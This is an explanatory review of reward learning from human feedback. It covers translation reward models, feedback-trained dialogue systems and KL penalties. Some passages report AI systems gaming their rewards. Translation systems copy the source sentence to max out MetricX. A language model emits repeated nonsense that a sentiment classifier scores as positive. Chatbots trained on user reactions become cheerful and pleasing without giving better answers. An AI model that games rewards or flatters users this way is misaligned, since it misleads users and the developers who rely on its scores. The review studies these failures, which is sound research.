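For the stars, they averaged the standardised ratings of each translation and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. The network then learned by regression, which means reducing the squared error of its predictions:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ (r(yᵢ) − r̂(yᵢ))²

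Here r(yᵢ) is the students' average rating for translation yᵢ and r̂(yᵢ) is the network's prediction. If the average is 0.7 and the prediction is 0.5, that translation adds 0.04 to the sum.

For the comparisons, they used the Bradley–Terry model, as the 2017 work on games and robots had done. With P for the predicted probability that a person prefers y¹ to y², the formula is

P = exp(r̂(y¹)) / (exp(r̂(y¹)) + exp(r̂(y²)))

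The loss compares this with Q, the share of students who preferred y¹:

L = −[Q log P + (1 − Q) log(1 − P)]

Suppose the network gives the two translations rewards of 0.8 and 0.3. The difference is 0.5, so the predicted preference for the first is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. If 10 of the 14 students preferred the first translation and the other 4 the second, Q is 0.714 and the loss is −(0.714 × log 0.622 + 0.286 × log 0.378) = 0.617. The loss would be lowest, at 0.598, if the network predicted 71.4%. That requires a difference of 0.92 between the rewards, so training moves them further apart.

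The network takes the German sentence and the English translation as sequences of word pieces, each represented by a list of 500 numbers. Two recurrent networks, one for each language, process the sequences forwards and backwards. A set of 700 filters then scans their combined output for patterns between 2 and 15 pieces long. The network keeps each filter's strongest responses and computes a single reward from them. It needs no hand-made features, so it can score translations as fast as the translation system produces them.

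A network like this would soon memorise 800 translations, so the researchers added auxiliary training data. They had the general system translate 10,000 sentences of general text, kept nine candidates for each from beam search, and scored all 90,000 against references with sentence-level BLEU. They drew each small training batch from these examples with a probability of 80%, and from the students' judgments otherwise, so the "human" reward models trained mostly on BLEU scores.

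To see how the reward models would perform without noise from human raters, they also trained both kinds on BLEU scores for the 800 translations. They tested all the models on 1,314 other TED translations by correlating the predicted rewards with TER. Since TER counts errors, a perfect reward model would have a correlation of −1.

| Judgments of the 800 translations | Regression on scores | Bradley–Terry on pairs |
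|---|---|---|
| Simulated with BLEU | −0.257 | −0.131 |
| All students | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| Most consistent students only | −0.234 | −0.126 |

All of these correlations are weak, but the regression model did clearly better than the pairwise model. Unreliable student raters can't explain the pairwise model's weak result, because it was just as weak when the comparisons came from BLEU scores. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted the small data set, which gave the pairwise model only 400 pairs to learn from.

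They also point out that the simulated preferences carried little information. They produced these preferences by putting the two BLEU scores into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of rewards. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 here, so even a perfect translation beats a worthless one with a probability of only 73%, and a difference of 10 BLEU points gives 52.5%. If they treated the auxiliary pairs the same way, as seems likely, most of the pairwise model's training examples rated the two translations as nearly equal.

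The test also favoured regression. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between translations of the same sentence, so adding 5 to the reward of every translation of one sentence would not change the loss. But the correlation with TER depends on how rewards compare across different sentences, and the pairwise model was not trained to make those comparisons. A fairer test would have checked how often each model picked the better of two translations of the same sentence.

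### Training the translator against the reward model

The translation system had been trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs of general text, and the task was to adapt it to TED talks. It sampled five translations of each German sentence, and the reward model scored them. A REINFORCE update then used each score minus the running average of the rewards.

The sampling was deliberately cautious, because a reward model may overrate translations unlike any it has seen. The researchers therefore lowered the sampling temperature τ, a number by which they divided the decoder's raw word scores o before turning them into probabilities:

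p_τ = softmax(o / τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while the 0.5 used here squares each one and rescales them to sum to 1. If three possible words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The system still samples alternatives, but seldom unlikely ones, so its translations stay close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Temperature and learning rate were the settings that mattered most. But a low temperature only keeps samples near the outputs the current model makes most probable. Those outputs change during training, and nothing holds the model near its starting point.

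For comparison, the researchers also trained directly on the 800 logged translations and their ratings, using the reweighted objective from the group's work on logs. The starting system scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks, and training produced these scores:

| Training | Simulated feedback | Students' feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Logged translations, no reward model | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, pairwise reward model | 27.8 | 27.8 |
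| Reinforcement learning, star-based reward model | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, every sample scored against a reference | 32.5 | – |

The star-based reward model roughly doubled the gain from the log, from 0.5 to 1.1 points, because it could score translations that no student had seen. Using only the most consistent students' ratings to train it made no further difference (28.1). The last row shows that the update rule could have gained far more with better scores. Ordinary training on TED references would have improved the result by as much as 7 points.

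The pairwise reward model may have had the same problem here as in the TER test. A running average works well only if the reward model scores all sentences on the same scale, which this one had not learned to do. With five samples per sentence, the researchers could have compared each sample with the other four instead, as RLOO later did.

It is also unclear how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the students' ratings. The human and simulated reward models shared the same 90,000 auxiliary examples, and their results were almost identical. The students' ratings may have been about as informative as BLEU, which would be impressive given that BLEU is also the test measure. Alternatively, the auxiliary examples may have produced most of the gain in both cases. A reward model trained on the auxiliary examples alone would have shown which explanation is right, but the study doesn't include one.

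The half-point gain from the log has a similar weakness. Half of the logged translations came from the system that had trained on TED references, so a learner could have improved just by imitating them, as happened in the eBay study. This study did not test for that by shuffling the ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can work with small amounts of fairly reliable human feedback. Their results are consistent with that, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline gain, and no person judged the final translations.

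### Stars or comparisons?

The Heidelberg researchers preferred star ratings, which were about as reliable as comparisons and gave better results in training. OpenAI chose comparisons a year later, and Ziegler and colleagues explain why in a footnote. In early experiments, people asked for an absolute number struggled to make consistent fine-grained distinctions, and comparisons were "almost as useful" on synthetic tasks.

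The two groups disagree less than it seems. OpenAI's remark is about fine-grained numbers, which are probably harder to give consistently than five broad grades. "Almost as useful" also fits the Heidelberg simulations, where the pairwise reward model finished 0.4 BLEU points behind. OpenAI's own choices were also often inconsistent. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four outputs, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with the hired labellers on 38% of sentiment choices and 46% of summary choices.

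More recent experiments help to separate two things that the Heidelberg study changed together: how many translations a person sees, and whether the person gives a score or a choice. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. In the standard method, MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), they saw one translation at a time and marked its errors, and the score followed from the number and severity of the errors. In a second version they marked errors in two translations side by side. In a third they only said which of the two was better, and by how much. The researchers converted all the results into preferences and computed alpha:

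| Method | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Marking errors in two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

The professional translators agreed about as weakly as the Heidelberg students had. Simply choosing between two translations was hardly more reliable than scoring them separately, though it cost about a third less. Reliability improved most when the translators saw both translations together and still examined each in detail. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, the translators marked it identically 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together.

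Raters who give absolute scores can also agree more when they see translations side by side. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues asked professional translators to mark errors in English–Japanese translations and score each one from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on the screen. With three translations instead of one, the average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20 points to 17, and the time per passage fell from 78 seconds to 54. However, translators were no more consistent with themselves (10.5 points, compared with 9.7). In a smaller trial with one translation at a time, clearer instructions, a tutorial and a scale with described levels reduced the difference between translators from 15.9 points to 13.4. The Heidelberg students had two sentences of instructions and a label for each star, so better guidance could probably have made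 their ratings more reliable without any comparisons.

The clearest result in favour of comparisons comes from outside translation. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by comparison and by rating. They turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. Ratings were still needed to show how good a painting was, since a ranking alone can't show whether the top painting is excellent or just the best of a poor group.

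Comparisons can also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, ten people repeated some comparisons after three days. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

Together, these studies suggest that comparisons are modestly more reliable than star ratings, and that much of this advantage comes from seeing the alternatives side by side. Users of a deployed system seldom get that view. The Heidelberg finding of no difference is plausible for a small study of translations, but it is a poor basis for preferring star ratings in general.

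### Turning ratings into comparisons

The way people give feedback need not determine how a reward model learns from it. In *ReMedy* (2025), Tan and Monz took existing absolute ratings of translations, paired up translations of the same sentence, and trained a Bradley–Terry model on the pairs. Their loss for a better translation y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ is

L = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − (h⁺ − h⁻))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and h⁺ and h⁻ are the human ratings. Subtracting the difference in ratings requires a larger gap in reward where people saw a larger gap in quality, so the model keeps some of the information that a plain preference throws away.

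The pairwise metric ranked two translation systems in the same order as human evaluators 85.8% of the time, compared with 82.8% for COMET-22, a widely used metric that learns by regression and uses the same underlying language model. For single translations, the figures were 55.4% and 54.5%. This reverses the Heidelberg result and suggests that the 2018 pairwise model was weak more because of its 400 pairs and training set-up than because it learned from comparisons.

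The pairwise loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so it doesn't stop the rewards themselves from growing. In a version with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, they rose to an average of 17. Adding a penalty for rewards outside the range from −3 to 3 raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 72.9%.

A theoretical result also supports asking people how much better one output is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no algorithm that sees only comparisons can always find the model a person likes best. In their proof, model A gives the better answer to one prompt and model B gives the better answer to another. Each person should get the model that does better on the prompt they care about more. But two people who care about different prompts make exactly the same comparisons, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both and will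 be wrong for one of them. This matters in practice if, say, one answer corrects dangerous medical advice and the other only improves the wording.

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected these amounts for over 25,000 pairs. Labellers said that giving an amount took 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. In 401 small trials, training on the amounts selected the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. In full-scale training, the two methods predicted people's choices about equally well, but training on the amounts did better on the pairs to which labellers gave the highest amounts.

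The result only partly supports the Heidelberg group's interest in absolute feedback, because the labellers still saw two answers side by side. Star ratings alone would not solve the problem, since five stars for a translated greeting and five stars for a translated dosage instruction look the same in the data.

### Learned quality metrics as rewards today

In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues noted that nobody had yet trained a translation system directly on the predictions of quality estimation models, which judge a translation without a reference. Such models are now a common source of reward. Xu, Zhao and colleagues considered expert comparisons too expensive, so in *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF* (2024) they used no human judgments and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model to prefer published human translations of books to machine translations of the same text. More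 often, developers use a metric trained on the human ratings collected at the annual WMT evaluations. Google's MetricX, for example, is trained by regression, like the Heidelberg star model but on a much larger scale.

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, including MetricX and AutoMQM. AutoMQM is a language model that learned from professional translators' error marks, so it can penalise the specific words that are wrong. In a human evaluation, the largest TranslateGemma model clearly beat the model it started from in seven of ten language pairs and was about level in two. It did worse from Japanese into English, where it mistranslated more names. The evaluation measures the combined effect of supervised training and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the rewards contributed.

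Translation systems can learn to exploit flaws in these metrics. *CAT-Translate* (2026), which also uses MetricX as its main reward, notes that the metric accepts output in any language, so a system may earn the best possible score by copying the source sentence. *Mending the Holes* (2026) lists more MetricX failures that lead to reward hacking, where a system raises its score without doing the task better. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) gives MetricX only half the weight in its reward, bases the other half on overlap with a reference translation, and penalises the system for moving away from its supervised starting point.

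Developers are also replacing trained metrics with general language models that act as judges. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that such judges agreed with human evaluators clearly better than COMET-22 did in WMT's 2026 test. Scores from ten runs of Tencent's own judge on the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 15.6 for scores from ten annotators. But a consistent judge can repeat the same mistake every time, and ten people differ in ways that ten runs of one system do not. The judge agreed with experts about which translation was better in 60% of pairs, compared with 55% for the average annotator, though three of the ten annotators agreed with the experts more often than the judge did. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found that language models generally ranked translations better when they saw two side by side.

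Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues at Cohere (2026) found in *North Small Translate* that training a quality estimation model on human labels alone barely improved it, possibly because the labels were inconsistent, so they used a strong language model's annotations instead. They also used a language model as the judge in reinforcement learning. This made the translations more faithful to the source but left the average quality score almost unchanged (80.1% before, 80.0% after). Translation got worse in a few languages with little training data because the judge was weak in them, and the team needed a further round of training on preference pairs to correct this.

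## Dialogue systems that learn from users' reactions

Researchers were training telephone information services on conversations with real people more than ten years before the translation experiments. Most of these systems were task-oriented, meaning they helped a caller do one thing, such as find a restaurant. A few hundred conversations were enough because the systems only had to choose between a few prepared actions. A chatbot that writes its own replies has to choose every word. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tried to train one on about 14,000 exchanges.

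### Learning when to ask and when to confirm

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, a service that told callers about things to do in New Jersey. It needed to know what kind of activity the caller wanted, where, and at what time of day. Designers disagreed about how such a system should ask for these details. It could open with "How may I help you?", which lets callers say everything at once but makes their speech harder to recognise, or it could ask for one item at a time. After each answer, it could ask the caller to confirm what it had heard or move on. The researchers identified 42 situations with a choice between two moves, which gives 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

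NJFun summarised each conversation in seven features, such as which item it was asking about and how confident the speech recogniser was. During training it picked its moves at random. Fifty-four AT&T employees made 311 calls to carry out set tasks, and the researchers used these calls to estimate how often each move led from one state of the conversation to another. They then calculated the value of every move:

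Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current state, a is the move, and R is the expected immediate reward. P is the probability that the move leads to state s′, and the maximum is the value of the best move in s′. Suppose that checking an answer leads to a state worth 0.6 in 80% of calls and to one worth −0.4 in the rest. Checking is worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.40. If moving on leads to each of these states half the time, it is worth 0.10, so the system should check. Repeating the calculation makes the reward at the end of a call count toward the value of the early moves that made it likely.

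The reward was 1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the right activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise. The learned policy opened with a broad question, asked a more specific one if it had to ask again, and asked callers to confirm their answers mainly when the speech recogniser's confidence was low. In 124 calls from 21 new people, the completion rate was 64%, compared with 52% during training (p = 0.059, just short of the usual significance threshold).

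Callers also rated each call as "good", "so-so" or "bad". On a scale from −1 to 1, their average rating fell from 0.18 to 0.11, which was not a significant change, even though the system was completing more tasks.

### Callers who misjudge success

The researchers could score NJFun's calls because they had set the tasks. In ordinary use, the caller's goal is unknown, so Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues used callers' ratings in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011). Their system, developed at Cambridge University, gave information about local restaurants, pubs and bars and chose among 11 kinds of action. At the end of a call, the caller pressed 1 if satisfied and 0 if not. The system's reward was 20 points if the caller was satisfied, minus one point for every turn of the conversation.

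Conventional methods needed about 100,000 conversations to train a system of this kind, so researchers usually trained on simulated callers. The Cambridge system learned faster because it assumed that similar situations call for similar moves. It also tracked how uncertain its estimate of each move's value was, so it could try moves that might turn out well and avoid those already shown to be bad. After 680 calls it did about as well as a version trained on simulated callers.

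The researchers then let the system keep learning, for a total of 2,960 calls from 252 people. Its performance slowly rose and fell rather than leveling off. The callers were paid workers with set tasks, so the researchers could compare the callers' judgments with what had happened in the calls.

| | Random moves | Learning from callers | Trained on simulated callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that callers rated successful | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
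| Tasks fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Completed tasks rated successful | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Incomplete tasks rated successful | 26% | 57% | 68% |

For the system that learned from callers, about a third of the positive verdicts came from callers who had not received everything the task required. Callers usually noticed a failure when the system behaved erratically but often missed one when it behaved sensibly. The completion figures are also flawed because a call counted as a failure if the caller forgot to ask for a postcode, even if the system had made no mistake.

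Still, two further tests suggest that wrong verdicts harm learning. In simulation, making 30% of the rewards inaccurate hurt learning much more than errors in recognising what the caller said. Gašić and colleagues also trained one policy on 1,952 logged calls and another on the 1,362 in which the verdict matched the log. The second policy did better despite having less data. They suggested that detecting callers' emotions might work better than asking whether they were satisfied. The MIT team tried something similar with chatbots eight years later.

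### A reward model that decides when to ask

The Cambridge group first tried a different solution, training a reward model on callers' judgments while the system was in use. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) tested it on a restaurant service that chose among 20 actions.

After each call, a neural network summarised the conversation in 64 numbers, and the reward model estimated the probability that the caller would consider it a success. If the estimate was between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asked, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The answer served as the reward and as a new training example for the reward model. Otherwise, the system used the estimate as the reward without asking. It asked more often during the first 50 calls.

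The reward model was a Gaussian process, a method that bases its prediction for a new case on similar earlier cases, with more uncertainty when there are few of them. The model also allowed for mistaken ratings, so a single odd one had little effect.

In three runs of 850 calls each, the system asked for a verdict about 150 times per run, after fewer than one call in five. Over the last 350 calls of each run, 90.9% of callers reported success, compared with 87.1% for a system that asked every caller and used the answers directly as rewards. The reward model therefore reduced the number of questions and probably also filtered out some careless answers. However, it recognised nearly every call that callers considered successful but only 52% of those they considered failures, which had become rare as the system improved. The main test also relied on callers' verdicts, which the group had already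 found too generous.

The Cambridge system learned a reward model from human ratings, used it for reinforcement learning and kept updating it. A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind did the same with human comparisons of clips from games and robots. The Cambridge system chose each move in the dialogue, but templates turned those moves into words.

### Comments and corrections

People in conversation often explain what went wrong, unlike a caller who presses 0. At Facebook, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) tried to use such explanations in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*. Their bot answered questions about films by choosing from a list of answers, and crowd workers commented on its choices in their own words. For example, when it gave "fantasy" as the writer of *Coraline*, a worker pointed out that this was a genre and suggested two names.

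The bot first learned from 1,000 questions with correct answers. It then answered 10,000 more, and the researchers compared two ways of learning from the results. In reward-based imitation, the bot trains on its own answers that were rewarded for being right. In forward prediction, it learns to predict the worker's comment from the question and its own answer. To predict "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton", it has to learn something about who acted in the film, which also helps it answer questions.

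| Training | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 correct answers only | 33.3% |
| Imitation, with a reward for every right answer | 37.5% |
| Forward prediction from comments | 35.8% |
| Both methods, but no rewards for the 10,000 new answers | 43.1% |
| Both methods, with a reward for every right answer | 44.1% |

Once the bot had the workers' comments, adding all the rewards improved accuracy by only one point. But the comments contained much more information than an ordinary user could provide, because the workers had the correct answers and often included them. People who ask a bot real questions usually don't know the answer.

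Forward prediction was also unstable. In one simulation, accuracy went from 100% to 30%, back to 100%, and then to 29% in successive rounds. When the bot was nearly always right, it received almost only praise, so it began to predict the same comment every time and lost what it had learned about the answers. Giving positive and negative comments equal weight in training prevented these drops in accuracy.

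In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) had a chatbot ask users for corrections. It chatted about everyday subjects by picking the most suitable of about 128,000 stored replies. After each user message, a classifier estimated whether the user was satisfied with the conversation. If the user seemed satisfied, the bot learned to imitate the message, on the assumption that either side of a casual chat can be a model for the other. If not, it asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and learned to predict the user's answer.

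The classifier worked well because a message such as "What are you talking about?" is a clear sign that the bot's reply was poor. With 1,000 training examples, it achieved an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. A method that asked for help whenever the bot had low confidence in its reply scored only 0.56, since confidence can be low simply because several replies would be suitable.

The researchers measured how often the bot picked a person's actual reply out of 20 candidates. A bot trained on 20,000 examples from human conversations improved from 30.3% to 39.7% after it also learned from 60,000 imitated messages and 60,000 corrections. When it started with 131,000 human examples, it improved only from 44.7% to 46.3%. On average, 20,000 corrections helped about as much as 60,000 imitated messages. Only about half of the corrections were usable as replies without changes, but each addressed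 a mistake the bot had probably made.

Hancock and colleagues also tried training the bot on its own replies when the user seemed satisfied with them. This lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 40.4%. The test scores a bot on whether it chooses the reply a person gave, so it may underrate other replies that users liked. The result is still a reason for caution about any method that reinforces a bot's own replies because users reacted well to them, as the MIT team set out to do.

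### Forty chatbots on a public website

The MIT bots generated their replies word by word. Jaques and colleagues trained more than 40 of them on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, then put them on a website where people could chat about anything. Over several months they collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. Because the replies came from a variety of bots, this log had some of the exploration that most logs lack.

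Users could upvote or downvote a reply, but the researchers mainly wanted to learn from what users wrote. They calculated rewards from the text afterwards, so they could test many definitions of a good reaction on the same conversations.

| Reward | How the researchers calculated it |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | A separate model predicts which of 64 emojis suit the user's message. Happy emojis add to the score and unhappy ones reduce it. |
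| Change in sentiment | Whether the user's most positive moment came after the most negative one |
| Laughter | The number of times the user wrote "ha" |
| Words elicited | The number of words in the user's response |
| Conversation length | The total number of turns, with more credit for later replies |
| Similarity | How close the bot's reply is in meaning to the user's message |
| Questions | 0.5 if the bot's reply contains a question word and 0.5 if it contains a question mark |

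When the reward is based on conversation length, the n-th turn of a conversation with N turns receives a reward of γ^(N−n) × N, where γ is less than 1. If γ is 0.5 and the conversation lasts ten turns, the ninth turn receives 5 and the eighth 2.5. A reply near the end of a long conversation therefore receives a much larger reward than one near the beginning, even if the early reply was what made the user stay.

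The reward for questions depends only on what the bot writes, so a bot can earn it without pleasing the user. The researchers counted similarity as a human reaction, but the similarity reward compares the bot's reply with the message it answers, so a bot could raise its score by repeating the user's words. They combined all seven rewards with similar weights, between 0.12 and 0.16, and gave the largest weight to the reward for the bot's own questions.

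### How a user's reply changes the value of a word

The translation methods gave each output one score and assumed it had no effect on the next sentence. In a conversation, a reply affects what the user says next and how the rest of the exchange goes. The MIT bots therefore learned the value of each move, as NJFun had done, but a move was a single word from a vocabulary of 20,000, and the state was the text of the conversation so far. No log could cover every combination of conversation and next word, so a neural network, initialized with the weights of an already trained chatbot, estimated the values.

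For each word a in the log, training moves the network's estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Within a reply, s′ is the text with the new word added, and the maximum is the estimated value of the best next word. The user speaks after the last word of a reply, so for that word the researchers added the user's response to the conversation and took the maximum over the first word of the bot's next reply. The response therefore both determines the reward r and changes the network's estimate of the value of the rest of the conversation.

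Suppose a user responds cheerfully to a bot's reply, giving it a reward of 0.8, and the network estimates the value of the best opening of the bot's next reply at 0.4. The researchers set γ to 0.5, so the target for the last word of the first reply is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0. If the reward arrives only at the end of the reply, the second-to-last word has a target of 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 and the third-to-last has a target of 0.25, once the network has learned the values of the words that follow. The translation systems that learned with REINFORCE instead applied a single score equally to every word.

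This method's weakness is that it takes the maximum of the network's estimates, which tends to select words the network has overrated. A bot that learns only from a log can't correct these errors by trying the words, so the researchers added a KL penalty and other safeguards.

### Which reactions made the best chatbot?

To compare the rewards, the researchers trained eight bots with the same algorithm, one on the users' votes and each of the others on one of the calculated rewards. They recruited 90 crowd workers, who gave 718 ratings over the whole study, which also covered other bots. After at least three turns with a bot, a worker scored it from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so the total could range from 5 to 35. These are the average scores, with the margins of error that Jaques and colleagues give:

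| Reward used in training | Total score | Interval | Quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 13.91–16.89 | 2.47 ± 0.32 |
| The bot's questions | 14.71 ± 1.63 | 13.08–16.34 | 2.29 ± 0.37 |
| Words elicited | 13.70 ± 1.44 | 12.26–15.14 | 2.11 ± 0.32 |
| Change in sentiment | 13.60 ± 1.63 | 11.97–15.23 | 2.02 ± 0.31 |
| Conversation length | 13.57 ± 1.84 | 11.73–15.41 | 2.20 ± 0.40 |
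| Users' votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 11.35–14.65 | 2.14 ± 0.38 |
| Laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 11.38–14.58 | 1.96 ± 0.38 |
| Similarity | 12.43 ± 1.75 | 10.68–14.18 | 1.93 ± 0.34 |

The researchers concluded that sentiment was the most promising reward and that learning from implicit reactions scales better than learning from votes. The evidence for both conclusions is weak. The intervals for all eight bots include a score of 14, so the ranking could easily have been different with other raters. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and the 2.4-point gap between sentiment and votes is close to the usual threshold for significance. But that gap is one of 28 possible comparisons between the bots, and the researchers report no test of it.

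The second-best bot was rewarded for asking questions, a simple rule that uses no human reactions and that the researchers could have written without collecting any conversations. It still scored only 0.69 points below the bot trained on sentiment. The bots trained on laughter and similarity scored below the one trained on votes. The table therefore doesn't show that implicit feedback in general beats explicit feedback.

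Votes were at a disadvantage because users seldom gave any, even though the researchers had asked them to. A signal this rare is of little use to a small service, but a larger one can collect many more votes, and a vote may still contain as much information as a cheerful message.

Some of the bots also failed to elicit the reactions they were trained to elicit. With new users, the bots trained on sentiment and on questions scored well on those measures, but the bot trained to elicit more words did not draw the longest responses. Jaques and colleagues suspect that about 14,000 exchanges were too few to learn this from. The bot trained on laughter became unusually supportive and cheerful instead.

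### Pleasing users without improving conversations

The most important comparison, reported in a footnote, is between the trained bots and the starting model. The trained bots drew more positive reactions from users but did not earn better quality ratings. Jaques and colleagues thought this was because their rewards did not fully cover what makes a conversation good. So although some rewards and algorithms gave better bots than others, the study doesn't show that people found any of them better than the starting model.

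The footnote gives no figures, and each bot received only about 50 ratings, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. But other results also suggest that the bots had learned to please users. All the bots trained on implicit reactions became more cheerful and supportive, and people tend to respond kindly to a kind chatbot even when it makes little sense. One bot answered "hey, what's up?" by saying, among other things, that it was "so happy that you're not alone", and the user thanked it for being nice. That exchange counts as a success when scored by sentiment, although the bot had hardly answered the question.

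The raters seem to have distinguished empathy from quality. The laughter-trained bot scored 3.20 for empathy, almost as high as the sentiment-trained bot (3.23), but only 1.96 for quality, the second-lowest score. These intervals overlap too, so the evidence is only suggestive. The researchers noticed a similar mismatch when they compared algorithms. The bot that drew the longest responses in its best conversations had lower overall ratings than some other bots, and they concluded that these rewards are not a perfect substitute for human judgement.

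There is still a reasonable case for using sentiment in small talk, because people make small talk partly for enjoyment, and a user's enjoyment is some evidence that the bot is doing its job. When a chat has no task to complete, researchers can't tell from a log whether the bot succeeded. The case is weaker for a system that gives information, because a caller may be happy with an incomplete answer, as the Cambridge experiments showed.

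In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) continued the group's work with a larger log. They collected 46,061 pairs of messages and replies and kept 45,179 after removing profanity, invalid messages and single-character responses. They also grouped the replies by whether users had upvoted them, downvoted them or not voted, to see which implicit signals best matched explicit approval. The first study lacked this useful check, though users may also vote for a reply because they find it charming.

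Eighty new crowd workers gave 600 ratings after at least six turns with each bot. The group's bots drew more positive responses and better quality ratings than bots trained with a leading method for offline learning. That comparison supports their algorithm, but it doesn't show whether training on reactions makes a bot better than it was before, which is the question raised by the footnote.

### Learning from conversations with language models

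Language models have made the question more pressing, because their users produce far more conversations than a university website could collect. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot on the hearts that users gave its replies, partly because hearts predicted who would come back. If the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up votes. This is only a correlation, and people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often. Returning also shows that a user found the service useful or enjoyable, but not that its answers were right.

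The chatbot's style changed much as it had at MIT, most visibly toward a more positive, "bubbly" tone. The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has turned down their request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias.

Other researchers have returned to the approach of Li, Hancock and their colleagues, trying to learn from the content of what users write. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large public collections of conversations with language models, WildChat and LMSYS. They tested whether a model learns more when training uses what the user complained about, such as a need for clarification, as well as the fact that the user was dissatisfied. Including this content helped on a test of short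 questions written by people but not on a test of longer, more complex ones. They describe users' feedback as noisy, and more clearly useful for understanding users than for training models.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) is more optimistic. Its method trains a model on users' comments and on their earlier conversations, which help show what each person prefers. The trained models met individual users' preferences better than strong alternatives did, and training on the comments also improved performance on reasoning tasks. Like the MIT team, the researchers trained their models on a fixed set of conversations. They expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning while people use it, but they didn't test this.

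A user's next message may have nothing to do with the reply before it, which is a problem for any method that interprets such messages automatically. For example, a user who has just received a draft email may then ask for the product of 27 and 4. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a self-distillation method, in which a model that sees the user's next message teaches the same model without it. When the next message was unrelated, the training signal was close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from it. A sentiment score lacks this protection, because a user's good mood raises the score of the bot's last reply even if the reply didn't cause it. Neither method detects a wrong answer if the user believed it and said thank you.

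## Keeping the trained model close to the original with a KL penalty

A model that only maximises a reward can learn to write text that scores well but reads badly. In an extreme case from OpenAI's 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to continue passages from novels, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. The model wrote much the same thing for every passage: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave these continuations a 99.97% chance of being positive, but it had been trained on product reviews, which don't look like this, so its score for such text meant very little.

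A KL penalty lowers the reward when the trained model writes text that the starting model was unlikely to write.

### The penalised objective

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With q(y) for the trained model's probability of output y, and p(y) for the starting model's, it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y) [log q(y) − log p(y)]

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's, taken over the outputs that the trained model produces. It is zero if the models are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the starting model gives three possible replies probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Using natural logarithms, a trained model that always gives the first reply has a divergence of log(1/0.70) = 0.36 nats, and one that always gives the third has a divergence of log(1/0.01) =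 4.6 nats.

The penalised objective divides the average reward by a constant c and subtracts the divergence:

L(q) = E_q[r(y)]/c − KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[r(y)/c + log p(y) − log q(y)]

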